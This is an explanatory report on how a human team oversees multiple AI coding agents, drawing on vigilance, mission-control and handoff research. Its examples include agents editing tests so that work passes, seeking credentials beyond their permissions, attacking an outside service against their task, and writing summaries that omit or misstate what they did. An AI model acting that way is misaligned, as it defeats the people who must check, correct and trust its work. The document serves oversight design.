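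A default action also settles who is allowed to act. *Reconciling Tensions in Security Operations Centers a Paradox Theory Approach* (2025) identifies a persistent tension in SOCs between acting quickly and having the authority to act. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the analyst's SOC could warn customers about an attack but had no authority to shut down network communications. If Ines, Marek and Leila agree on the defaults on Monday, the software can carry them out on Wednesday without anyone finding a manager first.

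The table below is a proposal for their migration. Each clock starts when the software sends the alert or request, even if no one has opened it. Pausing all twelve agents is a safe default because they work only on a test database and a shared copy of the code. Once the software has paused an agent over a possible danger, only Leila can restart it.

| Event | What software does at once | Who must respond, and how soon | If nobody responds |
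|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to log in to the live billing system | Blocks the login and pauses the agent | Marek within 5 minutes, or Leila within 15 | Software pauses all twelve agents |
| An agent changes a test | Keeps the change out of the shared copy | Marek within 30 minutes | Software pauses that agent |
| An agent asks to erase the shared copy's history | Holds the action | Ines and Leila within 4 hours | Software refuses, and the agent does other work |
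| An agent asks what the goal means | Pauses the part of the work in question | Ines within 2 hours | That part stays paused |
| An agent deletes invented customers from the test database | Records the deletion | Marek checks a sample by the end of the day | The agent continues |

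## How can a team keep track of work it cannot read in full?

Alerts cover only the problems that someone anticipated, so the person on watch also has to notice when an agent goes wrong in a way no rule describes. That person can't read everything, because one engineer's agents can write more in a week than anyone could read in that time. Marek will see a small part of what Ines's twelve agents do, and for most of the four days that part will look fine.

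### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory version of the job, observers watched a clock hand move one step at a time for two hours and reported the rare jumps of two steps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events vigilance, and they have since found the same decline in many other laboratory tasks.

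*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed Mackworth's experiments. Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance with a half-hour break, a phone call during the watch, or feedback on the observer's performance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what gets worse. Observers may become less able to tell a double jump from a single one, or they may see it just as well but become more reluctant to report it. They may also stop looking for a while. One explanation for the reluctance is that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. A supervisor of agents could easily become reluctant for the same reason. If 98% of Marek's alerts are false, he learns to assume that the next one is probably false too.

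Laboratory observers also know that nobody gets hurt if they miss a jump. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) looked for the decline in real work, using records of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. Screening detected cancer in about 0.8% of the women. The experts found cancers at the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 cases, which took most of them over two hours. They also got faster, from 74 seconds a case to 55, and raised fewer false alarms, as the share of women they sent for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%.

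These experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them do so. The researchers found only four earlier studies of the question in real work, with mixed results. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, resting when they chose, spotted as many simulated threats as screeners who worked for 20 minutes. But wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, and radiologists in Norway found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on.

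The closest evidence on AI agents is less encouraging than the English study. Anthropic's professional testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. The main reason for the difference is probably that each request interrupted the testers' coding task, while the mammogram experts' job was to judge cases, though the experts' training must help as well. If so, Marek will do better judging a series of cases at his own pace than watching a log scroll past while he does something else.

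### Taking over from automation

Even an alert supervisor can be slow to step in, because people learn less about a job by watching it than by doing it. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with help from an expert system. When the system failed, those who had lost track of the situation, which engineers call being "out of the loop", took longer to decide.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 studies that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload. But when the automation failed unexpectedly, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They accept that the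 2014 analysis included few studies of professionals doing realistic work.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. More automation didn't make the operators worse at handling failures, and it improved their awareness on one measure. The paper concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also found benefits in a complex control environment, where people's workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions.

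Wickens and colleagues object that the nuclear study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve stuck open, but the software guiding the operators kept working, so it may simply have helped them deal with the valve. They add that only eight crews took part in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest they felt out of the loop. They call the effect in real control rooms an open issue.

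Their distinction is useful for supervising agents because both kinds of failure will happen. The agents can probably help Ines find the fault if a test server breaks while they are working well. But if the invoice agent has misunderstood the invoices, she is in the same position as the people in the laboratory studies, and its help may make things worse.

One way to keep track of an agent's work is to take part in it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) gave 16 people an agent that divided its work into steps they could inspect and change, and compared it with an ordinary agent. Users caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. Ines can't work this closely with twelve agents for four days, but she could join each of them at a few important decisions. Experienced users seem to want something similar. Of the 21 surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred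 their coding agents to check in at key milestones.

### One picture or several?

A team can keep track of more work than one person can, but only if its members don't all attend to the same thing. In Endsley's account of teams, each member needs to understand their own job, and members need a common understanding only where their jobs overlap. In 2006 Neville Stanton and colleagues went further, arguing that awareness is spread across a team and its equipment. Different people hold different parts of it, and two people can reasonably see the same event differently because they need it for different purposes. The team works as long as each part reaches whoever needs it in time.

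Suppose an agent changes a test. Marek knows which lines changed, Ines knows why the test exists, and Leila knows which other agents could have made the same change. A dashboard that shows all three the same twelve rows contains little of this knowledge. Having everyone read everything would be worse, because the team would spend three times as long learning the same facts.

When team members each follow a different part of the work, a part can go unwatched without anyone realizing, as the agents' message board did at OpenAI. Ines's team should therefore share a short list of the goal, the paused agents and who is on watch, and everyone should keep up with it. The team should also write down who follows what. A note like "Ask Leila about passwords" takes a few seconds to read and saves Marek from following passwords himself.

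### Overhearing in mission control

Space shuttle controllers kept track of one another's work mostly by listening to voice loops, audio channels they heard through a headset. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, is based on more than 130 hours of observation during four missions and 27 simulations. Controllers could listen to any loop but speak on only a few. Each typically followed at least four at once: the flight director's, the astronauts', one for their own back room, and one for conferring with controllers of connected systems.

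Experienced controllers listened for anything they didn't expect rather than following every word. In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. She discussed the readings with her back room while listening for signs that the astronauts or other controllers had noticed something odd. Then she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that part of the power supply had failed, which would account for her readings. Because she was listening, the electrical controller didn't need to work out that she should know.

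Listening in also gave people time to prepare. When the mechanical controller reported a hydraulic leak on a real mission in 1996, many of the other controllers immediately began listening to that controller's back room. The flight director soon asked each controller what would happen to their systems if the mission ended after three days instead of seven. Those who had been listening had a head start on the answer.

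The loops carried different amounts of detail. Back-room controllers discussed fluid levels and whether temperature could explain them, while the flight director heard that there was a leak and what it meant for the mission. Patterson and colleagues contrast this with a hypothetical system that let every controller view every other controller's screens. Such a system would share the raw data but not the judgment of the person who understood it. A shared page of agent logs has the same weakness.

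Controllers could also listen before interrupting a colleague, to judge how busy the colleague was. In a crisis, they could say "Break! Break!" on the flight director's loop to get everyone's attention. But every broadcast took some of each listener's attention, so controllers kept that loop for important news.

The study explains why experienced controllers valued the loops but doesn't compare them with a team that had none. Some misunderstandings still occurred despite mission control's communications, as when the order to shut off the coolant on Atlantis went unanswered.

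### What agent supervisors could overhear

When one person reads a log, the rest of the team doesn't learn what was in it. If Marek spends an hour on the invoice agent's log and Leila spends an hour on login records, neither will know what the other found unless they message each other.

The team could copy the loops with two written channels. In the detailed channel, Marek posts his thoughts as he works: "Invoice agent has been on discounts for 50 minutes. Checking whether it's stuck." The main channel is only for events that could change what someone else does: "Invoice agent paused. It edited a test so that one-cent differences pass. Refunds may have the same problem." A person should write these messages, because an automatic feed of every agent action would recreate the logs. Anyone on the team can read both channels, and a team of twelve would have a separate detailed channel for each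 project.

Marek can't read messages and logs at the same time, so an open voice call would work better during a busy hour. The team should set up the text and voice channels before the agents start, so that nobody has to work out who belongs in which one during an incident. The agents shouldn't have access to either, because an agent under investigation could learn what the investigators suspect.

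Such a channel might have helped OpenAI. If the people who found the message board on June 27 had posted about it in a channel followed by whoever approved restarts, that person could have asked about it on July 7, but might also have scrolled past the post. Mission control reduces this risk partly by making controllers learn which loops matter to their jobs, and an oversight team would have to do the same.

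### How people oversee agents in practice

Live monitoring seems to be rare even among experienced users. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while the agent worked. They put their effort into writing instructions, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the result.

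The developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing agents' work. They assumed that an agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed its tests, and that a quick look would reveal problems. They also trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another gave the same task to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

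These shortcuts are sensible for small tasks, which are mostly what these developers gave their agents. The paper suggests that this is why they could skip live monitoring. On a four-day migration, a developer taking the same shortcuts would miss the invoice agent's edited test, since the tests passed and the plan looked fine. One developer who did read every line explained that colleagues rely on him or her to know exactly how the code works.

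Correcting an agent midway was hard too. One developer found that redirecting an agent didn't work, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. After any fix, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed something else.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people as they completed 400 web tasks with an agent. Some stepped in briefly and handed control back, some alternated with the agent throughout, some took over late and finished the job themselves, and some hardly intervened. People often stepped in because they saw the agent doing something they hadn't thought to rule out, such as buying the wrong brand of toothpaste. So watching an agent can also show people what they forgot to ask for, which no check against the original instructions would find.

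The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would intervene. Their best general model judged 85.3% of steps correctly. It timed some interventions correctly, but a model that never predicted an intervention would have got the same score. Sixteen people rated an agent that used such predictions to decide when to ask for help, and their ratings were 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the original agent. But most of the tasks lasted only a minute or two, and the ratings don't show that anyone caught more mistakes.

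For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer was within the permitted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had worked.

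They also describe an error that is even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible.

Reading the full record would in principle reveal such mistakes, but it takes a long time. Passi and Singh cite a simple geography question that took five cooperating agents 90 messages and 7,230 words to answer, which is 29 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. They argue that displays should be "actionable, not exhaustive", showing people the few signs that would lead them to step in. One scientist in the laboratory they studied did this with a graph of a fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something was already wrong. The fieldwork covers a few cases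 in detail, so it can't show how common such mistakes are or how many a better display would catch.

### A status display for the migration

Better displays save time, but they don't necessarily make people more accurate. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found that people located key elements of agents' records 38% faster with its visual display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people missed small but important errors in an ordinary list of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. A team could easily end up worse off if its members become more confident without becoming more accurate.

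The display below is a proposal, and Ines's team should test it before relying on it. It shows the invoice agent on Wednesday morning.

| Line | What Marek sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Same invoices as the old program, to the cent | Ines's written goal, which agents can't edit |
| Present step | Translating discounts, step 6 of 14; 50 minutes so far, twice the usual time | The approved plan and the record of changed files |
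| Deviations from plan | Changed a test, though the plan covers only invoice code | A comparison of the changed files with the plan |
| Permissions in use | Old code, shared copy and test database; no other attempts | Login and access records |
| Next irreversible action | Step 11: erase the shared copy's history, which needs Ines's and Leila's approval | The approved plan and the team's list of irreversible actions |

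The page shows the goal because Marek didn't write it and may be watching several projects. Time on the current step is a crude signal, but the developers in the interviews treated unusually long runs as a sign of trouble. Deviations matter most, so the software should move any agent with one to the top of the page. If two agents have made the same kind of change, it should show them together, since a shared misunderstanding is more urgent than a single slip.

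The last line is the least reliable because it rests on the plan, which the agent may abandon. Something irreversible can still happen after the display says "none expected", so software has to hold any such action that wasn't on the display. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a similar combination of a plan preview, confirmation before irreversible steps, and a way to pause or take over. *Atlas* (2026) describes a tool called OrchVis that already does part of this by tracking progress toward goals across several agents.

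The migration also needs a check like the one on the fly's legs. Every hour, software could run the old and new programs on a thousand invented customers and plot the difference for each invoice, which should always be zero. Marek would notice a scatter of one-cent differences at a glance, even if every test had passed. The graph has to show individual invoices because a total can be right by luck, like the speed of the one fly, if a cent too much on one invoice cancels a cent too little on another.

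### Checking the agent's own summary

Nothing in the display relies on the agent's account of its work. Checking the work against that account compares one piece of the agent's writing with another. Summaries are still tempting because they are short and usually well written. One developer quoted by Dhanorkar and colleagues reported being able to "easily eyeball" an agent's explanation and see that it had done the right thing.

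Omissions are a bigger problem than false statements, because a reader can check every sentence of a summary and still miss what it leaves out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) turns this problem into a test in which monitoring software has to find important choices an agent didn't bring to the user's attention, such as assumptions it made where the instructions were incomplete, and point to the evidence.

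Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs. Marek should do this in both directions. He first picks a few claims in the summary and looks for the record that supports each one. Then he checks the record of changed files for changes that the summary doesn't mention. The first check would have confirmed that the invoice agent's tests passed, while the second would have led him to the edited test. Software can do most of the second check by listing every changed file that the summary leaves out.

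An agent's reasoning is a better source than its summary, but Marek should use it mainly as evidence against the agent. Investigators learned a lot from reasoning in which OpenAI agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence because, as Passi and Singh point out, agents' explanations can be incomplete, deceptive or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

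### Keeping the skills to supervise

All these checks need someone who would recognize a bad invoice program. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult problems but takes away the routine work that taught them to handle those problems. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on what they had learned from running the plants by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

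AI agents may now be at the same stage. In the *Hedwig* survey, 20 of the 21 respondents had been programming for at least eight years, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", citing research that links heavy use of AI with weaker critical thinking and loss of skill. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns a page to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that people have to follow in order to judge it.

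Their slogan is too strong as a general rule, because the English mammogram experts became more accurate over hours of checking images. But those experts were doing the skilled work themselves, which supervisors of agents stop doing. The mammogram study also measured single sessions, so it doesn't show what happens to a skill over years of leaving the work to a machine.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Ines could translate one small piece of each migration by hand, then compare her version with an agent's. This would take perhaps half a day and show her which parts of the old code are confusing. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people write down their own view before they see the AI's. Before Marek reads why an agent changed a test, he could note what the test should check, so that a fluent explanation is less likely to sway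 him.

Simulations let people practice responding to failures that rarely happen. Mission control's simulations involved a full set of astronauts and controllers and trained them to respond to unexpected problems. Before the migration, Ines's team could spend an hour practicing on a recorded run from an earlier project, with a fault added, and time how long it takes to find the fault, pause the agents and confirm that they have stopped. Practicing on a recording takes few resources and can't damage anything.

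Both ideas are plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Mitchell and colleagues propose them but don't test whether they preserve people's ability to supervise agents. A team that adopts them should at least record whether people work faster or catch more problems.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

Airports routinely add images of weapons and other threats to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. An oversight team could similarly plant a known mistake in the material the person on watch reviews. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that a reviewer who misses the mistake should take a break, change tasks or be retrained.

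There is some evidence that planting mistakes could improve attention as well as measure it. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The researchers varied how often it appeared, from 2% of the rows to 36%. When larger disks were more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms. Planted mistakes make problems seem more common, and telling Marek afterward whether he caught one gives him the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers.

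Airport baggage screeners who spot planted images of threats may still miss real objects, perhaps because they learn what the planted images look like. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. Similarly, a team that plants an edited test every week will get good at finding edited tests but may not get better at finding other problems.

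Results from a few planted mistakes are also easy to misread. If Marek catches eight of ten, his true catch rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. If a larger team catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. So a few planted mistakes can show that something is badly wrong, but they can't rank one person against another. Ranking people would also give them a reason to hunt for the planted mistakes and neglect everything else.

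Leila could plant the mistakes in Ines's migration. She would put a false entry in Marek's copy of the record of changed files, never in the code, and keep a sealed note of what she had added. If Marek reports it, she tells him at once, before he pauses any agents. If he misses it, she tells him at the end of the day and they look at what he was doing at the time. He may have been tired, or the display may have put the entry at the bottom of the page, where it was easy to miss.

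## What must be passed on at a shift change?

By six on Wednesday evening, Marek knows things about Ines's agents that aren't on the status display. He remembers why the team made the test files read-only, and he suspects that the invoice agent is getting discounts wrong. Whoever takes over from him will know only what he passes on and what they can find in the records. A shift handoff is the transfer of information and responsibility from an outgoing person to an incoming one. Researchers have studied handoffs in spaceflight, air traffic control, aircraft maintenance and hospitals, but apparently not yet among people who supervise AI agents.

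### Sixteen handoffs during a shuttle mission

The 1996 hydraulic leak that led shuttle controllers to listen to one another's voice loops also showed how a problem passes from shift to shift. NASA's *STS-76 Mission Summary* reports that the leak began during the climb to orbit and stopped after the system was off. Managers judged the system stable and went ahead with a full-length mission, so each new shift had to understand the leak.

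Emily Patterson and David Woods watched 16 handoffs among the controllers responsible for the space shuttle's mechanical systems. Shifts overlapped by an hour, but the briefing was much shorter. According to Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), incoming controllers read the logs first and then questioned their colleagues for about five minutes. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) puts the typical briefing at ten minutes.

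The incoming controllers asked open questions such as "What's going on?", and much of what the outgoing controllers told them was interpretation. A log can record the cabin pressure, but an outgoing controller can add that it has been changing oddly and nobody knows why. Eight of the 75 questions the researchers counted, such as "Do you know that for sure?", were meant to find errors. The controllers used the rest to open a topic, ask for detail or confirm that the listener had understood.

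Outgoing controllers also passed on their opinions about what should happen next. One shift thought the leaking power unit should stay off during the return to Earth. Knowing this, the next controller could defend the recommendation if someone reopened the decision. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, describe what seems to be the same leak, and add that controllers changed the order in which they shut down the power units to learn more about the fault. Someone who read only the log might have taken the unusual order for a mistake.

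The handoff continued after the conversation at the desk. The incoming mechanical controller heard from three more colleagues on the new shift, then briefed the new flight director over the voice loops. The outgoing shift listened, so anyone who had explained the leak an hour earlier could hear whether the incoming controller had understood it. In one exceptional case, the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because nobody had yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

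Patterson and Woods found that a missed update could lead people to drop or redo work that was in progress or already agreed, or to change a plan for no good reason. Supervisors of agents should worry about needless changes of plan, because they can reverse a colleague's decision by typing a few words to an agent.

The study covered one mission with a small group of experts. NASA was already good at handoffs, so the study can't show how much worse the mission would have gone with poor ones.

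### Nineteen strategies out of 21

Patterson and colleagues listed 21 handoff strategies and looked for them in mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, a US railroad dispatch center and an ambulance dispatch center in Toronto. They found 19 of them in at least one of these places.

| Purpose | Strategies found | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Make the briefing accurate | 6 of 7 | Talked face to face, let both people raise topics, limited interruptions and put off other work |
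| Make it accurate and quick | 6 of 7 | Checked the displays and read the log, usually before talking; in mission control, the outgoing person also wrote a one-paragraph summary |
| Give access to information | 2 of 2 | Handed over tools, current paperwork and handwritten notes |
| Show who is responsible | 2 of 2 | Took over the seat or the headset only once the briefing was complete |
| Catch misunderstandings | 2 of 2 | Let colleagues overhear, or had the outgoing person stay and watch |
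| Avoid a bad moment | 1 of 1 | Finished critical work before handing over |

The signals that showed who was responsible were small, but people took them seriously. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in your headphones before the other person had handed over. An oversight team working on laptops has no chair or headset to pass on, so two people can easily each believe the other is watching.

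Good displays shortened the briefings. Ambulance dispatchers could see where the ambulances were on a map, so they talked about what the map got wrong or left out, such as a faulty position signal or a broken stretcher. Marek can likewise skip anything the status display shows correctly.

Nobody in any of the four places repeated the information back to check it, or covered topics in the same order every time. The researchers reused notes that observers had taken for other purposes and didn't measure whether any strategy prevented errors, so this doesn't show that those two strategies are useless. Mission control came out ahead partly because many of the strategies on the list came from there.

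### How air traffic controllers hand over

US air traffic controllers follow a written procedure called a position relief briefing. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) breaks the handoff into four steps and warns that major problems occur when people rely heavily on memory.

The incoming controller begins with a preview. They work through a checklist, read the displayed status of equipment and procedures, listen to the radio, and match the aircraft they can see with the flight information. They then tell the outgoing controller that they are ready to talk.

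In the verbal briefing, the outgoing controller covers the traffic, which aircraft are in radio contact, and anything abnormal that the status display doesn't show. The incoming controller asks questions until they understand the situation. Both controllers are equally responsible for making the briefing complete.

Responsibility passes at a definite moment. The incoming controller states or signals that they have taken the position, and the outgoing controller releases it and notes the time.

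The outgoing controller then stays to go over the checklist and notes again, mention anything they forgot, and watch whether their colleague needs help before signing off. The procedure calls for extra care when people merge or split positions, as supervisors at Reagan National could do before the 2025 collision. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2026), which took effect in July, also requires controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing.

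### Are the first minutes more dangerous?

Many accounts of handoffs claim that errors cluster just after a new person takes over. *Passing the Baton* (Parke, Hobbs and Kanki) cites a study of US radar facilities in which a quarter of controllers' errors (letting aircraft get closer together than the rules allow) fell in the first 15 minutes after a briefing. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) cites another study in which each of the first three ten-minute periods contained 15–18% of these errors.

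These figures are weaker evidence than they look. If every controller worked for exactly an hour and errors were spread evenly, a quarter of them would fall in the first 15 minutes and about 17% in each ten-minute interval. Real working periods vary in length, and only the long ones reach a ninth ten-minute interval, while all of them include the first. More errors would therefore occur in the early intervals even if the risk never changed. Bailey and colleagues note that the earlier researchers couldn't settle this without knowing how long controllers usually stayed at their positions.

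The first minutes after a handover may still be risky, because a new controller may take over when traffic is heavy and needs time to understand the situation. Years of work on the briefings hadn't changed the pattern by 2008, which suggests that a better checklist can't fix the whole problem. Bailey and colleagues argue that a complete briefing doesn't guarantee that the listener is mentally ready.

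They describe a shortcut that experienced people may take. An incoming controller should work out the outgoing controller's plan, project it forward, and then adopt or change it. Someone who knows the sector well may skip this and rely on a general feel for the traffic, and could then miss, for example, that the old plan depended on turning one aircraft within ten minutes. A supervisor who has run many software migrations could make the same mistake with Ines's agents.

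The review is also short in practice. Bailey and colleagues say that outgoing controllers usually watch for less than 30 seconds, whereas shifts in mission control overlap for an hour. Thirty seconds would be almost useless with agents, because a misunderstanding about an agent might not matter until it asks its next question two hours later.

### A structured handoff in nine hospitals

The best evidence that better handoffs reduce harm comes from medicine. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues trained junior doctors in the children's departments of nine hospitals to use a method called I-PASS. The letters stand for the parts of the handoff, in order, which are illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning (what might go wrong and what to do about it), and synthesis by the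 receiver, who repeats the main points.

The researchers compared six months before the training with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in total. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100 admissions. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else improved care over the same period. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, going from 3.0 to 2.8 cases per 100 admissions. If the later patients had been healthier, that figure would probably have fallen too. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much the five-letter mnemonic contributed, because the hospitals introduced it along with workshops, practice sessions, new written documents and feedback from senior doctors. Errors fell significantly at only six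 of the nine hospitals, so a team could adopt the method and see little benefit.

I-PASS has a fixed order and requires the listener to repeat the information back, the two strategies that Patterson and colleagues never saw. Expert controllers may manage without them because their colleagues overhear the briefing and can correct it. Marek and his replacement will often be alone on a call, so they should use both.

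They can't copy the pace of two and a half minutes each, though, because twelve agents would take half an hour and the 48 agents in the four-project team would take two hours. Marek should spend most of the handover on the agents that need attention and cover the others in a sentence.

### When the only handoff is a note

Aircraft maintenance often relies on written handoffs, because the next mechanic may arrive after the last one has gone home. In 1991 a Continental Express flight crashed in Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The night before, mechanics had removed a row of fasteners from the tail and nobody had put them back. Parke and colleagues report that the NTSB found someone might have caught the mistake if the outgoing and incoming shifts had followed their handoff procedures.

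An experiment tested written handoffs with 50 people working in groups of five. Each person had ten minutes to look for corroded nuts and washers on a set of eight bolts, find replacement parts in a manual, and fit any parts that the previous shift had ordered. The task was too long for one shift, so everyone had to leave some of it to the next person. They had five minutes to prepare the handoff, and a different kind of handoff was allowed in each room.

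| Handoff | Bolts with errors, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Written notes only | 6.2 |
| No message, just the parts on the bench | 4.8 |
| Notes and an audio recording | 4.0 |
| Notes and a video | 3.6 |
| Notes and a conversation | 3.5 |

People who could use only paper wrote the longest notes, but the next shift still made the most mistakes. It made more mistakes with these notes than with no message, though that difference wasn't statistically significant and may be due to chance. The recordings worked nearly as well as the conversations. Parke and colleagues think this means tone and gesture helped more than the chance to ask questions, although incoming workers asked almost four questions per conversation.

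This was a laboratory task with ten-minute shifts and people who weren't mechanics. Written handoffs seem to have worked in a real case, the Mars Pathfinder mission, where for 55 Martian days an online report was the only contact between the two shifts operating the rover. Parke and Mishkin (2005), in *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication*, say that the report worked very well, but they give no error rates, and Mishkin worked at the laboratory that ran the mission. Unlike the people fixing bolts, the rover shifts used a report with a fixed structure and already knew their equipment well. If a supervisor can't meet their replacement, a structured note with a short screen recording is probably the best substitute.

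### What is different about an agent

Unlike an aircraft or a spacecraft, an AI agent can lose its instructions when its supervisor changes, or start other agents overnight. A handoff between agent supervisors therefore needs some items that the older aviation and spaceflight checklists don't have.

The goal may have changed since someone wrote it down. Ines answered questions and corrected agents on Monday and Tuesday, and some of those answers may exist only in a chat with one agent. Patterson and colleagues describe a 1995 case at a Tampa hospital in which surgeons amputated the wrong leg. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the schedule, and a nurse didn't mention the mistake when handing off to the operating team's nurse.

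The handover note should say when each permission ends as well as what it covers, because the tax agent went looking for another password when its own expired. The note should also list subagents, since pausing an agent may not pause the ones it started. At OpenAI, staff overlooked one running checkpoint until July 29. The incoming supervisor also needs to know whether an agent has a new model or has lost its memory, because its behavior yesterday may then be a poor guide to its behavior tonight.

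Finally, the note should include what the outgoing supervisor suspects. Parke and Mishkin cite two nursing studies in which a list of events gave the next shift a less accurate picture than a description of problems, hypotheses and intentions. Marek may hesitate to write down a hunch that could be wrong. The team should make clear that a wrong hunch won't be held against him, or he'll leave hunches out.

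### A handoff for Wednesday evening

Suppose the company lends the team a fourth person, Jonas, who will watch the agents from six until midnight and then pause them all for the night. Marek writes the note below. It is an illustration, and no one has tested the format.

| Item | What Marek writes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall state | Ten agents look fine. Watch invoices closely and refunds a little. | Jonas gives all twelve equal attention and sees too little of the invoice agent |
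| Goal and changes | Same invoices as the old program, to the cent. Monday: copy the old rounding of half-cents, even though it looks wrong. Tuesday: leave out store-credit refunds, which the company is dropping. | Jonas notices the strange rounding and tells an agent to correct it |
| Permissions | Test files are read-only. The tax agent's database password expires at 10 p.m., and Leila will issue a new one at 9:30. | The password expires and the tax agent searches for another, as it did on Tuesday |
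| Open alerts | At 5:20 the reports agent copied 300 files to a temporary folder. I opened the alert but haven't investigated. | Jonas sees that Marek opened the alert and assumes that he dealt with it |
| Suspicions | I think the invoice agent rounds each discount separately, when it should add them up first. The hourly comparison shows no differences, but hardly any of our invented customers have two discounts. | Jonas sees a row of zeros and looks elsewhere |
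| Subagents | The reports agent started three at 4 p.m. and one is still running. You have to pause it separately. | Jonas pauses twelve agents at midnight and leaves a thirteenth running |
| Model and memory | The invoice and refunds agents restarted at 3 p.m. on a newer model, with empty memories. The others are unchanged. | The refunds agent goes back to store-credit refunds, and Jonas assumes Ines has approved it |
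| Next irreversible step | The invoice agent's step 11 erases the shared copy's history. It shouldn't get there before Thursday. | A request to erase the history tonight looks routine, when it would mean that the agent had skipped several steps |
| If something goes wrong | If any agent tries to change a test, pause all twelve and call Leila. Only she can approve a restart. | Jonas pauses one agent, and the others go on making the same change |

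The suspicion about discounts is the easiest item to lose. If two discounts are each worth 52.6 cents, rounding them separately takes 106 cents off the bill, while adding them first takes off 105. A customer with one discount gets the right invoice either way. The tests pass and the graph stays flat, so Jonas would not find the problem in any record. With the note, he can ask Leila or Ines for a hundred invented customers with two discounts each and find out in a few minutes whether the suspicion is right.

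Some of these omissions matter more in combination. Ines gave the refunds agent the correction about store credit on Tuesday, and Wednesday's restart erased it. Jonas needs to know both facts to see that someone must give the agent the correction again. Marek could have done so at three o'clock, and writing the note may well make him realize that he didn't.

The handover needs a conversation as well as a note. Jonas looks at the display and the records, reads the note, and then calls Marek. He repeats the main points in his own words: the invoice agent may be wrong about discounts, the tax agent needs a password before ten, and one subagent must be paused separately. Then he says that he has the watch, and the display shows his name in place of Marek's. Marek stays available for half an hour. During that time he listens as Jonas tells Leila how he understands the situation, much as mission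 control's outgoing shift listened to the new flight director's briefing. If an alert is still in progress at six, Marek keeps the watch until the agents involved have stopped.

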